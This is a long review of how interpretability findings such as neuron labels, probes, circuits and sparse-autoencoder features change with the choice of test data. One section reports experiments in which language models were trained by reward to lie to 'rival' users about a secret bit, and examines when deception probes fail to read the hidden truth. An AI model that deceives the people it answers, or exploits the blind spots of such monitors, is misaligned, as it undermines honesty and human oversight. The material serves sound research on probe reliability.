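# How interpretability and audit findings depend on the choice of test data

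## Where test data enter an interpretability finding

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Training sets the connections between neurons automatically, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to. Researchers find out afterwards by running the model on a set of inputs and looking at which ones produce high activations, so their findings can depend on the inputs they choose.

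Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used a method called NetDissect to label the neurons of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. NetDissect uses a collection of images in which people have marked the objects. It finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and names the neuron after the object that overlaps best with those regions. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with an image collection called ADE20k (score 0.069) and "horse" with another called Pascal (score 0.171). Both scores cleared the method's usual threshold of 0.04, so a researcher who had only one of the collections would have had no warning that the label depended on it.

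The test data for an interpretability finding are the inputs used to produce it. Machine-learning papers often reserve the term for the held-out examples used to score a finished model, but a finding about a model usually depends on other inputs too. Researchers use labelled fitting data to learn a detector or a direction, and evaluation data to score the result. Reference data provide a comparison with what the model would have done if a word or an activation had been replaced. Most findings also average over many inputs to produce one number, which therefore depends on the mix of inputs.

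### What goes in and what comes out

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks interpretability methods by the strength of the evidence they give, from tests of outputs to causal analysis of a model's internals. All of these methods use test data, but at different points.

Neuron labels and concept explanations describe parts of a model in words. The researcher supplies the model and a collection of inputs, and gets a phrase for a neuron or a list of concepts associated with an output class. In language models, the labelled unit is now often a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Labelling is largely automatic. In the typical procedure, as *Building Auditable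 AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, a language model reads a small sample of documents that activate the feature to varying degrees and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, where the feature will be active in other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Researchers use one set of texts to suggest a feature's label and another to score it, so a context missing from both affects neither the label nor the score. In *From Input to Output* (2026), for example, the stored text samples for one SAE feature did not contain "endforeach", a PHP keyword. But when the researchers placed candidate words in six short templates, "endforeach" activated the feature more than any other candidate in five of them and came second in the sixth.

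A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, for instance whether a statement is true or a request harmful. Labelled inputs go in, and out comes a detector that gives any new input a score. One common construction needs hardly any training. The researcher averages the activations over inputs that have the property, averages them over inputs that lack it, and subtracts:

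u = mean activation (property present) − mean activation (property absent)

The score of a new input is the product of its activation with the direction u. Every difference between the two groups affects u, wanted or unwanted. If the true statements in the fitting data happen to be longer than the false ones, u also reflects length. Length is then a confounder, a property that correlates with the target in the data and can be mistaken for it. Fitting and evaluation data may also come from quite different sources. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that researchers build from one set of contrasting prompts and then score on another without refitting. The paper argues that the standard check on a probe, refitting it with shuffled labels and measuring how much accuracy remains, does not transfer unchanged to such directions.

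An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input, such as a word in a review or a pixel in a scan, contributed to an output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classes attribution as a local explanation, meaning one that concerns a single observation. The score still depends on more than that observation, because a contribution is measured against a reference. SHAP, a popular attribution method, leaves out parts of the input and has to fill the gaps with other values. Suppose a linear credit model multiplies income by 2, and an applicant's income is 5. Against a reference income of 0, income contributes 2 × (5 − 0) = 10 to the score. Against a reference of 4, it contributes 2 × (5 − 4) = 2. Both numbers are correct, but they mean little unless the reference is known.

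Circuits are subsets of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who report them, carry out a given behaviour. What goes in is a set of prompts that call for the behaviour, usually with a corrupted partner for each prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The researcher replaces the activations of some components S with reference activations, often those from the corrupted prompt, and records how far performance M drops. Barez and colleagues write the effect on a prompt x, and then on the behaviour B as a whole, roughly as

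s(S, x) = M(model on x) − M(model on x, with S replaced)

s(S, B) = average of s(S, x) over the prompts x that represent B

The reference data determine the replacement, and the effect is then averaged over the prompt set. An average effect of 0.5 can mean an effect of 0.5 on every prompt, or an effect of 1 on half the prompts and none on the rest. In the second case, a researcher with a different mix of prompts may well keep different components. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting coverage, which is the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum.

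Some tests examine only a system's outputs. The tester sends inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes them, for example as an error rate. Many outside auditors can run only this kind of test because they have only query access, with no view of the internals or the training data. Test data enter only as evaluation data and through averaging, but averaging alone can change the result substantially. Suppose a moderation system misjudges 2% of English posts and 20% of posts in a smaller language. An auditor whose sample is 90% English and 10% the smaller language will report an error rate of 3.8%, while one who splits the sample evenly will report 11%.

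### Three measures

AUROC measures how well a detector separates positives from negatives, as the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. If a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At 0, every negative scores above every positive, which can happen when a direction learned on one dataset points the opposite way on another. The choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of positives. For example, a detector of harmful requests will look better when tested against cooking recipes than against a pharmacist's questions about poisons.

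Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, such as those of two probes for the same property fitted on different data. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|). Identical directions score 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) score 0.71. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always score close to 0.

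Two probes with a low cosine similarity can both be good detectors. If two neurons always rise and fall together on the available data, a probe that reads only one of them and a probe that reads only the other will have the same AUROC on those data, even though their cosine similarity is 0. The probes will give different results on inputs where the two neurons do not rise and fall together.

The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members across both. NetDissect's overlap score is the same ratio, applied to image regions. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 distinct edges between them, so they score 14/26, or 0.54, even though each shares 70% of its edges with the other. The chance level depends on the size of the pool. Two random picks of 10 features from 250 have a Jaccard index of about 0.02 on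 average, so a value of 0.1 would be poor agreement in absolute terms but still several times chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable SAE label scores are, therefore reports the ratio to chance.

### Three questions about the same finding

Asking whether a finding "holds up" may mean asking whether it is still true for a new sample of the same kind of input, whether it is true for a different kind of input, or whether it measures the property it is named after. These questions can have different answers, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

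Van der Ben and colleagues separate measurement noise from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs behind a finding and the inputs to which someone applies it. In one experiment, they draw new activating examples from the same text collection and score the same features again. The draw is arbitrary, so it should not affect which features look well explained, and any change counts as measurement noise. In another experiment, they switch from the Pile, a large and mostly English text corpus, to web text, Wikipedia or computer code. This is a distribution shift, and it makes a changed score harder to interpret. If a feature scores well on one collection and badly on code, the score may be noisy, or the feature may be specific to certain kinds of text, in which case the change correctly reflects the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues accept specialisation as a possible explanation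 when the collections differ a lot, but find it much less plausible when both consist of general web text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, defines the object of an explanation as a network together with a distribution of inputs. By that definition, neuron 239's two labels, one relative to ADE20k and the other relative to Pascal, need not contradict each other. The view is coherent, but the qualifier is easy to lose because "the horse neuron" is shorter than "the neuron whose best match among Pascal's marked objects is a horse". People also usually want to apply a finding to inputs that nobody has tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, warns that explanations checked only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends controlled shifts, with inputs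 that keep the supposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts.

A finding is valid if it shows what it is claimed to show, and a stable result can still be invalid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, applied to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. The network had learned nothing, yet the probe reached better than trivial accuracy under cross-validation, which fits the probe on part of the data and scores it on the rest. The result held on new samples of the same kind, but it was not evidence of what BERT had learned about sentiment.

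*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) traces many such errors to claims that go beyond the evidence. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. An intervention provides stronger evidence because it shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour, though only under the conditions tested.

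A larger sample of the same kind reduces noise but does not remove a confounder. A wider range of inputs may not remove it either. If true statements are longer than false ones in each of five datasets, a probe that measures length will appear to measure truth in all five. In the extreme case, called perfect aliasing, two candidate labels agree on every example used to fit the probe, so researchers cannot determine from the fit which one the probe measures. Distinguishing them requires inputs on which the labels disagree, and researchers must think of the second label before they can look for such inputs.

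### How the concern became a research problem

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) named the problem early, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found clear patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of BERT, but the patterns changed when the sentences came from another text collection. They advised testing every hypothesis on several datasets. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave the problem its own heading in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey that set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Question 107 is how researchers can mitigate, or account for, the sensitivity of interpretability results to the choice of dataset.

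Anwar and colleagues considered analysing a model on all of its training data as a remedy, but judged that this would take too much computation. Even finding the documents that most activate each neuron would take computing time proportional to that of the original training. Using only a subset, however, risks leaving out concepts that the model uses. They proposed methods that start from a small seed dataset and add inputs likely to contain new concepts.

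Barez and colleagues (November 2026) argue that researchers should evaluate claims about a model's internals on five dimensions, one of which is stability. The variations they list include random seeds, small changes to settings and paraphrased prompts, but not a change to a different kind of dataset. Their formulas define the behaviour under study by the set of prompts.

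## Theory: why inputs can leave a finding undetermined

Even when a researcher samples carefully and makes no coding errors, the inputs can leave a finding undetermined for three reasons. First, two labels may coincide throughout the fitting data. Second, many findings are averages over inputs, so they have no definite value until someone chooses the inputs. Third, several explanations may fit everything the researcher can observe, which is the hardest problem to resolve.

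### Two labels, one probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect harmful requests, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless ones. All the harmful requests happen to be commands ("Tell me how to get into my neighbour's house") and all the harmless ones happen to be questions ("When does the library open?"). Labelling the requests by harmful content therefore gives the same labels as labelling them by imperative wording. The fitting algorithm uses only the activations and the labels, so it returns the same probe whichever property the researcher meant the labels to represent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing.

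The fit itself may have a single best solution. What remains open is the meaning of its score, and this matters once the probe meets inputs on which the labels disagree:

| New request | Harmful? | Command? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How could someone enter my neighbour's house unseen?" | yes | no | 0.7 |
| "Which pills would make a guest pass out?" | yes | no | 0.2 |
| "List the library's opening hours." | no | yes | 0.9 |
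| "Translate this menu into French." | no | yes | 0.6 |

There are four harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful request has the higher score in only one of them (0.7 against 0.6). As a detector of harm, the probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.25. As a detector of commands it wins the other three pairs and has an AUROC of 0.75. The two values must sum to one, whatever the scores are, because each pair that counts as a success under one label counts as a failure under the other (a tie counts as half for both):

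AUROC(command) = 1 − AUROC(harmful)

The identity requires the labels to be opposites on every evaluation input. If the new set also contained harmful commands, the sum could take other values.

The 0.25 could mean that the model does not register harm in questions, or equally that the probe detects commands fairly well. A researcher who sees only this number may conclude the first. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of confirmation bias here, because people who train a probe on a named concept readily assume that the probe captures it. Adding harmful questions and harmless commands to the fitting data would rule out the possibility that the probe is detecting commands.

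Confounders that overlap only partly with the property can also shift a probe's direction, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains geometrically.

### A game with allies and rivals

In work on deception probes, a probe for truth sometimes scores below chance on a model that deceives. A natural reading is that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. This pattern led Jayabahu to build a setting in which the competing labels are known exactly.

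In the game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same label on ally trials and opposite labels on rival trials. In the main version, the model answers with a code letter, and the code changes on every trial, so the probe cannot rely on the letter alone.

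Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on this game by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1.5 for a false answer to a rival and a penalty of 2 for a true one. The trained model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted probes to the activations just before the answer. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the identity above, this is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A truth probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so a linear probe could still recover the true bit.

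Other reward-trained models gave the same contrast. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.023 on Qwen2.5-14B, while the mixed probe scored 1.000 on both. But aliasing does not force a probe to invert. With a different step size and batch size, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-fitted truth probe then scored 0.815. The labels on the ally trials were still indistinguishable, so they fit both readings, and an experiment is needed to determine which one a particular probe follows.

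A side experiment has the same problem with a different pair of labels. The prompt describes two quantities, such as 74 items in one queue and 21 in another, and the bit depends on which is larger. When the rule was always "more than", the bit coincided with the position of the larger number. Jayabahu froze a probe fitted under that rule and scored it on trials with the opposite rule, where its AUROC was 0.000 at two middle layers.

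Jayabahu states several limits of the main comparison. The mixed probe had about 700 fitting examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, and the mixed probe also had labelled rival trials to learn from. Without a comparison at equal size, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be picking up a retained copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. The queue task tests this possibility because the model has to infer the bit. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. However, this model deceived on only about 55% of rival trials, and three attempts to train the behaviour by reward on an inferred bit failed.

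Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have none.

### Refitting can look like a change in the model

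Researchers who compare a model under several prompts often fit a new probe for each. If the AUROC then changes, either the activations have changed or the probe has, and the AUROC alone is not enough to tell which.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials for the other 14 wordings. Probes refitted to each wording on ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, a spread that could be mistaken for a large effect of the prompt. On one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. The usual validation on ally trials could not have distinguished them, because both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

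Freezing probes does not always work. Mixed probes fitted on the stated-bit game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on the inferred-bit task with the reward-trained Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before interpreting any difference as a change in what the model represents.

Aliasing can also be partial, and then researchers can measure it without fitting a probe at all. Many deception probes learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, in the hope that this also separates honest answers from lies. If each trial appears once under each instruction, and the model lies at rates d(honest) and d(deceptive), the two labels agree on a share

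γ = ½ [(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Jayabahu's Llama model lied on 11.8% of such trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. The remaining fifth or so of the trials can show which label a probe follows. At γ = 0.95, a researcher who wants at least 25 such trials needs about 500 in total. At γ = 1, no number is enough.

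### An importance score is an average over inputs

Circuit research has a problem related to aliasing that doesn't involve labels. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from the same kind of score as Barez and colleagues, the change in output when a researcher replaces a component's activation. They write it as S(e, x, x′), where e is the component, x is a clean prompt and x′ is its corrupted counterpart, which supplies the replacement activation. The score is negative if performance falls. A researcher can compute it exactly for a single pair of prompts.

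A circuit is supposed to describe a behaviour, though, and a behaviour covers many prompts. The target is therefore an expectation,

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with pairs (x, x′) drawn from a distribution D

and D appears in the definition. Méloux and colleagues conclude that importance is not a fixed property of the component, and they found that the scores of single pairs vary widely even within one distribution.

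A larger sample from D reduces the noise in an estimate of μ(e), but if two researchers use different distributions, their estimates will approach different numbers as their samples grow. If a component's average score is −3 on one sentence template and +1 on another, its importance in an even mix is −1. If only a quarter of the prompts use the first template, its importance is ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 1 = 0, and a researcher who keeps only components with large averages will discard it, even though it matters under both templates. Neither researcher has made an error, because they measured different behaviours, probably under the same name.

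D includes the corrupted prompt paired with each clean prompt, as well as the clean prompt itself. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on its answers. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly differed from question to question. The two interventions test different senses in which the neurons could be important. The first tests whether the answer depends on the neurons having roughly their usual values, and the second tests whether they carry anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

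### Several explanations for the same evidence

In the cases so far, the researcher could at least say which further inputs would help. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind cannot determine it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a compact formal version. Let o stand for everything on record and z for something hidden, such as the reason for a decision. Any account of how the hidden part relates to the record, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution

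p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

and summing over z returns the same p(o) every time. Suppose a moderation system removes 30% of posts, and every removed post contains both a threat and a slur. One account attributes all the removals to the threats, while another attributes half of them to the slurs. Both match the record perfectly, and both give the right forecast for more posts of the same kind. They disagree about what will happen if users leave out the slurs.

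Interpretability researchers can open a network and intervene on it, unlike someone who has only a record of its decisions. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this access is enough to single out one explanation. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate. One of the tasks was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. They searched in the two usual ways, by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. For a single XOR network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error and 159 error-free ways to map a candidate algorithm onto the activations. The counts grew steeply with network size.

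A finding can remain undetermined even after every possible input has been tested. XOR on two bits has only four possible inputs, and it can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output on all four inputs, so we cannot tell from the outputs which one was used.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, as when several probes fit the same activations equally well. This calls for tighter limits on which explanations are admissible. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. For example, if an output neuron fires whenever A or B is active, and both are always active, then either one alone is a sufficient circuit.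 This calls for more varied interventions, such as switching A off while leaving B on.

Narrowing the question, for example by studying fewer kinds of prompt, cannot rule out any explanation and may let more in, because an explanation that is exactly right on a large set of prompts is also exactly right on any part of that set. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but not in a symmetric case like A and B above, where the two candidates are equally simple.

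A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the limits on admissible explanations matter. It concerns a popular test in which the researcher proposes an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then swaps in activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every output remains reachable from every layer. The paper also reports experiments with perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

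The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Allowing only linear maps also removes the problem in its general form, but this relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, which the test itself cannot confirm.

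### Is it enough to predict and control?

Some researchers will reply that this matters little, because an explanation is a tool. On this view, if an explanation lets people predict or change the model's behavior, a second one that works equally well is not a problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats this as a serious position with a long history in the philosophy of science, and suggests that researchers state which practical goal an explanation should serve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this view.

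The pragmatist's reply has merit, but it greatly limits what one can claim. Someone who adopts it can say that a description works for certain purposes, on particular inputs and interventions, but not that it is how the model does the task. On ally trials, Jayabahu's refitted and frozen probes predicted equally well, so anyone who judged them by usefulness on those trials would have had no reason to prefer either. Judging explanations by how well they help people control the model doesn't solve the problem, because explanations that fit the same record can lead people to choose different interventions, as with the threats and the slurs. The pragmatist still needs test data that resemble the situations in which people will use the tool.

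Researchers who do want to find the one true mechanism need evidence that singles it out, so identifiability is a precondition for their work.

### From possible to common

These arguments show that the inputs can leave a finding undetermined and why larger samples may not help, but not how often this happens. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures other groups have reported with deception probes, and a network trained on XOR is very different from a commercial language model.

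Yavuz offers one of the few counts in pretrained models, using two-step riddles. In one, the answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba) to the final one (Scar). Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In some of the riddles where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The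 search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it may have missed alternatives elsewhere in the network.

Even where alternatives are common, they may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that perform the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In that case, a researcher loses little by picking one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same theory but finds that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so the choice matters. The theory is compatible with both results, so finding out which is typical requires experiments that change the data and record how the finding changes.

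## Experiments that change the data: neuron labels, concepts and sparse features

The simplest of these experiments keeps the model and method fixed, changes the dataset and compares the findings. Researchers have done this with neuron labels since 2021 and, more recently, with sparse autoencoders, where the data influence both which features the autoencoder learns and how they are labelled.

### Labels from the strongest inputs

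To label a neuron from its strongest inputs, a researcher runs a collection of texts through the model, ranks them by the neuron's activation and reads the top few. If they all mention a date, the researcher labels it a date neuron. This procedure leaves out texts that activate the neuron only moderately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested BERT on four collections of text: Quora questions, question-and-passage pairs, Wikipedia and novels. Annotators read the sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection at a time and noted any pattern. They found one in 80% of these sets, against 14% of sets of random sentences, so most of the patterns were probably real. But a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. Linear combinations of neurons also had different patterns in different collections, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not avoid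 the problem.

The paper gives two main causes. One is that common text collections cover only narrow slices of the possible English sentences. The other is the geometry of BERT's embedding space, where each sentence is a point and similar sentences lie close together. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space. The sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common, and a reader will find a theme whether or not the direction encodes it. In another collection, a different cluster of sentences lies farthest along the same direction, so the theme changes. The paper also allows for annotator error, and the 14% rate for random sentences gives an idea of its size.

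A broader collection helps with the first cause but not much with the second, because the top-ranked sentences may still cluster together. To address the second cause, a researcher has to test the label on sentences chosen independently of the ranking.

### Labels from marked image regions

NetDissect, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the reader with a calculation of overlap. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, give the details. A neuron's most active regions, M, are those above a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. The score compares M with the area L that people have marked as showing a concept c:

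score(c) = total area of (M ∩ L) / total area of (M ∪ L), summed over all images

The label depends partly on how much of the image area each concept fills. M always covers about 0.5% of the total area, which limits the score a neuron can get for a rare concept. If buses fill 0.01% of the area, no neuron can score above 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for "bus". That is below the usual threshold of 0.04, so even a neuron that responds to every bus would get some other label or none.

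Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the labels of 123 neurons that passed the threshold on both ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The main text reports that 60 of the neurons (49%) got very different labels, while the supplement reports 69 (56%). The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the count involves judgement. For example, the supplement treats "car" and "bus" as radically different but "runway" and "airplane" as similar.

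An obvious objection is that these neurons simply respond to several concepts. Neuron 239 might detect both pool tables and horses, and each image collection might reveal one half of the truth. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring both labels on both collections:

| Neuron | Label | Score on ADE20k | Score on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table (from ADE20k) | 0.069 | 0.000 |
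| 239 | horse (from Pascal) | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent (from ADE20k) | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 257 | bus (from Pascal) | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 383 | bed (from ADE20k) | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| 383 | curtain (from Pascal) | 0.064 | 0.079 |

If a neuron responded to both concepts, both labels should pass the 0.04 threshold on the same collection. Only 7 of the 69 neurons, including neuron 383, met this condition, so Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that multiple concepts do not explain the changes.

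Many of the low scores have another possible explanation, which weakens the test. For 20 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train" or "potted plant", and that label always scores zero on ADE20k. ADE20k seems to use other names for these things, since its labels for neurons include "autobus", "plane", "railroad train" and "plant". A zero for "bus" may therefore mean only that ADE20k has no such label. Rarity can also lower a score, as in the bus calculation above. The test does show that few of these neurons fit both labels well within one collection, but neuron 239 could still respond to both horses and pool tables.

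Even if the objection is right, the labels are still wrong, because a neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables is not a horse neuron.

Labels can also change when the images stay nearly the same. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the labelling images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This changed the labels of up to 28% of the neurons in the deeper layers of a scene classifier. They also tested MILAN, a method that writes a short description from a neuron's strongest images. On a scale where 1 means an identical description, the similarity before and after the noise averaged 0.89 in an early layer and 0.83 in the last one tested. (Someone who distorts the images deliberately can change far more labels, which matters when an auditor relies on data supplied by others.)

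Near ties probably account for some of these changes. On ADE20k, neuron 383 scores 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain", so a small disturbance could swap them. Some of the relabelling between ADE20k and Pascal may therefore reflect fragile labels rather than different image content. It is unclear how much, because the noise study used a different network and a larger set of labelled images, so its 28% cannot simply be subtracted.

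*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to identify fragile labels. The researcher resamples the original images many times with replacement, labels the neuron on each sample and reports how often each concept is chosen. A neuron labeled "bed" in 55 of 100 samples and "curtain" in 45 would get both labels, with those probabilities. But every sample is drawn from the same images, so a neuron could be labeled "horse" in all 100 samples from Pascal and still be labeled "pool table" on ADE20k.

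### Class explanations and concept directions

Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the classifier's outputs by fitting a logistic regression for each scene class. The regression predicts the network's decision from the objects marked in an image, with a penalty that favours short lists of objects. For "corn field", the most important objects were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. For "hockey arena", they were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal.

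Differences in the images probably explain much of this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The regression picks out whatever distinguishes the images that the network classifies as corn fields from the rest of the collection, and in Pascal this apparently included dogs.

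Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well each collection could stand in for the network's training images. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer had full access to the network's internal features, but it matched only 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation limited to a list of marked objects uses less information than this layer did.

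They recommend using a collection that resembles the training data, though they acknowledge that few large collections have labeled concepts. This is sensible for finding out what the network learned, but someone who wants to know how it behaves on other images needs a collection that resembles those images.

A collection also limits the concepts that an explanation can use. In another experiment, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Simple classifiers recognised each of these less well than the network recognised bathrooms, which makes it doubtful that the network identifies a bathroom by first finding a toilet. The median normalised average precision was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. Part of this gap may exist because the network learned from far more images than the concept classifiers did.

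TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a linear probe for a concept to the activations of one layer. It represents the concept by the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. For instance, a step toward "striped" might raise the score for "zebra".

Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted such directions for 32 concepts, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal. The directions worked well on the dataset they were fitted to, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the paper's text (0.087 according to its table), ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The layer has 512 neurons, so random directions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of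 zero, and most concepts scored only slightly higher than that.

The low similarity between the two vectors means that neither can be treated as the network's direction for "rock". Editing activations along one vector changes a quite different combination of neurons from editing along the other. The ADE20k direction might still find rocks in Pascal, because each AUROC comes from the direction's own collection and very different directions can rank images in much the same order. Some of the disagreement may also come from the fitting procedure, since Ramaswamy and colleagues do not compare directions fitted on two halves of ADE20k.

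### Testing written explanations of neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and to score them by how well they predicted the neurons' activations, the usual test. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random 300 of these on different inputs.

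They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every input the explanation describes and no others. They looked for missing activations by having another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, then placing these in sentences. They looked for unexpected activations by searching a large text collection for passages that activate the neuron and checking whether those passages fit the explanation. The neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

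The original score could miss such errors because it used ten examples per neuron, five with very high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but carries the explanation "2000 and 2001". Half of this explanation is wrong, and only an example containing "2001" can reveal it. If one text excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random examples does is

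1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

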